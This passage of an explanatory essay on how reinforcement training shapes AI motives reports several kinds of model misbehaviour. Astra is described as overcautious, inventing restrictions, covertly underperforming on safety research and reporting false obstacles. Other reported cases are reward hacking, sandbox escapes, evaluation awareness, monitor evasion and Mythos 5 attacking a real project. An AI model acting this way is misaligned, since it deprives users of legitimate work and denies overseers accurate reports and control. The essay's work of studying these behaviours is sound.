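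The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style requests. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. The kind of task had come to signal which behaviour to produce, somewhat like the light behind a pigeon's disc. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, required only a change to the instructions used during training, so that they permitted or even requested the unwanted behaviour. Two teams had described it the month before. One of them trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but answered in English. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training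 did not make it a habit. When Anthropic's researchers told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

Two models can cheat about equally often and receive about the same score for it, yet develop very different dispositions because one had permission to cheat and the other did not. This shows that reward doesn't settle a model's motives. Marks and colleagues compare rewarding a model for cheating it was permitted to do to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

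Some of this evidence also fits Byrnes's account. He predicts that a model rewarded for breaking rules without being caught will come to like breaking rules, which is roughly what Anthropic observed. The inoculated model had permission, so it was never rewarded for breaking a rule. The two accounts differ more over a model whose rewarded conduct is nearly always good. Byrnes expects the rare undetected violation to corrupt it eventually, while under the persona account thousands of decent replies would probably outweigh a few bad ones. No experiment has yet settled which prediction is right for a model trained mostly by reinforcement.

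The trainer also can't use inoculation against cheating that nobody has thought of, because they have to know which misbehaviour to permit. Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating during training either, so the developer still has to get rid of it by other means.

### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

Developers have become much better at reducing misbehaviour they can measure. Anthropic tests its Claude models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it has deliberately weakened. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out of the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

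This is a real achievement, and it is some evidence about the model's motives. In most of those scenarios the model had to fail the task to stay inside, so a model that cared only about finishing would have kept escaping. Other results support the same conclusion. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research trained o3 against a single kind of covert behaviour, and found that covert actions of many kinds fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests. When an early version of Mythos Preview, a Claude model from April 2026, broke rules and covered its tracks, Anthropic was fairly confident that it was trying to finish the user's task by bad means. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as seeing no sign of an unrelated hidden goal.

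But all of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. This probably explains part of o3's improvement, since o3 mentioned the possibility of a test about twice as often after the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests in 2025 and generally behaved "unusually well" once it had, according to the Anthropic report quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

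The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases this version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without believing it, and a sensible agent might do so before any risky step. But at that rate, only 40 cases in 1,000 show what the model does when the thought doesn't occur to it. Even if it behaves well in all 40, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time in such cases. That limit applies to real work only if the 40 cases resemble it, which is doubtful, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

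How much this matters depends on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published a good deal about how often its models suspect a test but very little about the effect of that suspicion. Investigators who could read the models' internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't measure whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

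A model convinced it is in a test may behave better than it would in the world, because someone is watching, or worse, because nothing seems to be at stake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project after failing at its assigned task. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model often justified such attacks by treating real targets as simulated. That belief does not fully excuse Mythos 5, because when AISI repeatedly told it that its targets were real people with no part in the test, it often acknowledged the harm and carried on. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Reinforcement evidently leaves room for very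 different dispositions, even among models that can do similar work.

### A model that quietly did less

In August 2026 researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was strangely bad at helping with safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A project on measuring AI sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly once they switched to another model.

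To find out whether the subject of the work was responsible, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the company's findings, says the code in each pair was technically identical and only the names, comments and documentation differed. One version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

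Open refusals explained little of the gap. Without them it was still 5 percentage points, and it was 4.7 points when OpenAI also left out every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt, however brief. This links the poor work to doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, because whatever made Astra do less may also have made it write about ethics.

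Readers of the report disagreed about why the model behaved as it did. Sabotage of safety research is close to the worst thing on Byrnes's list, since a model that weakened such work could help later models escape control. But OpenAI searched many reasoning records and found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to hold safety research back as a strategy. The company's simplest explanation is excessive caution. Much safety research involves unpleasant tasks, such as training a model to evade its monitors, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a commentary on the findings, one OpenAI employee thought the drive behind the behaviour was not especially malicious. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda answered that a well-aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

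Both could be right. A model might have a decent motive for avoiding the work and a bad habit of hiding that it has avoided it. Rewards could easily produce this combination if graders marked down refusals and failed to notice poor work. OpenAI found that, in certain tests, one grader used in reinforcement learning somewhat favoured covert underperformance over either refusing or doing the job properly. The gap between the two kinds of task also grew during reinforcement learning, from almost nothing to 6 points, but the company could not establish that this grader was the cause.

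The episode also does not show that OpenAI was losing control of its models' behaviour in general. OpenAI says that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so a developer who looked only at the count of violations would have seen an improvement. OpenAI also says that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. It bases this mostly on tests in which it had told the models to try.

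OpenAI also investigated a set of written examples from another stage of training, which made Astra more inclined to invent restrictions and stop work in the name of safety. When OpenAI took the finished model and subtracted the weight changes those examples had produced, the gap disappeared. Further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour, so OpenAI had found a way to remove it without finding out why Astra behaved that way.
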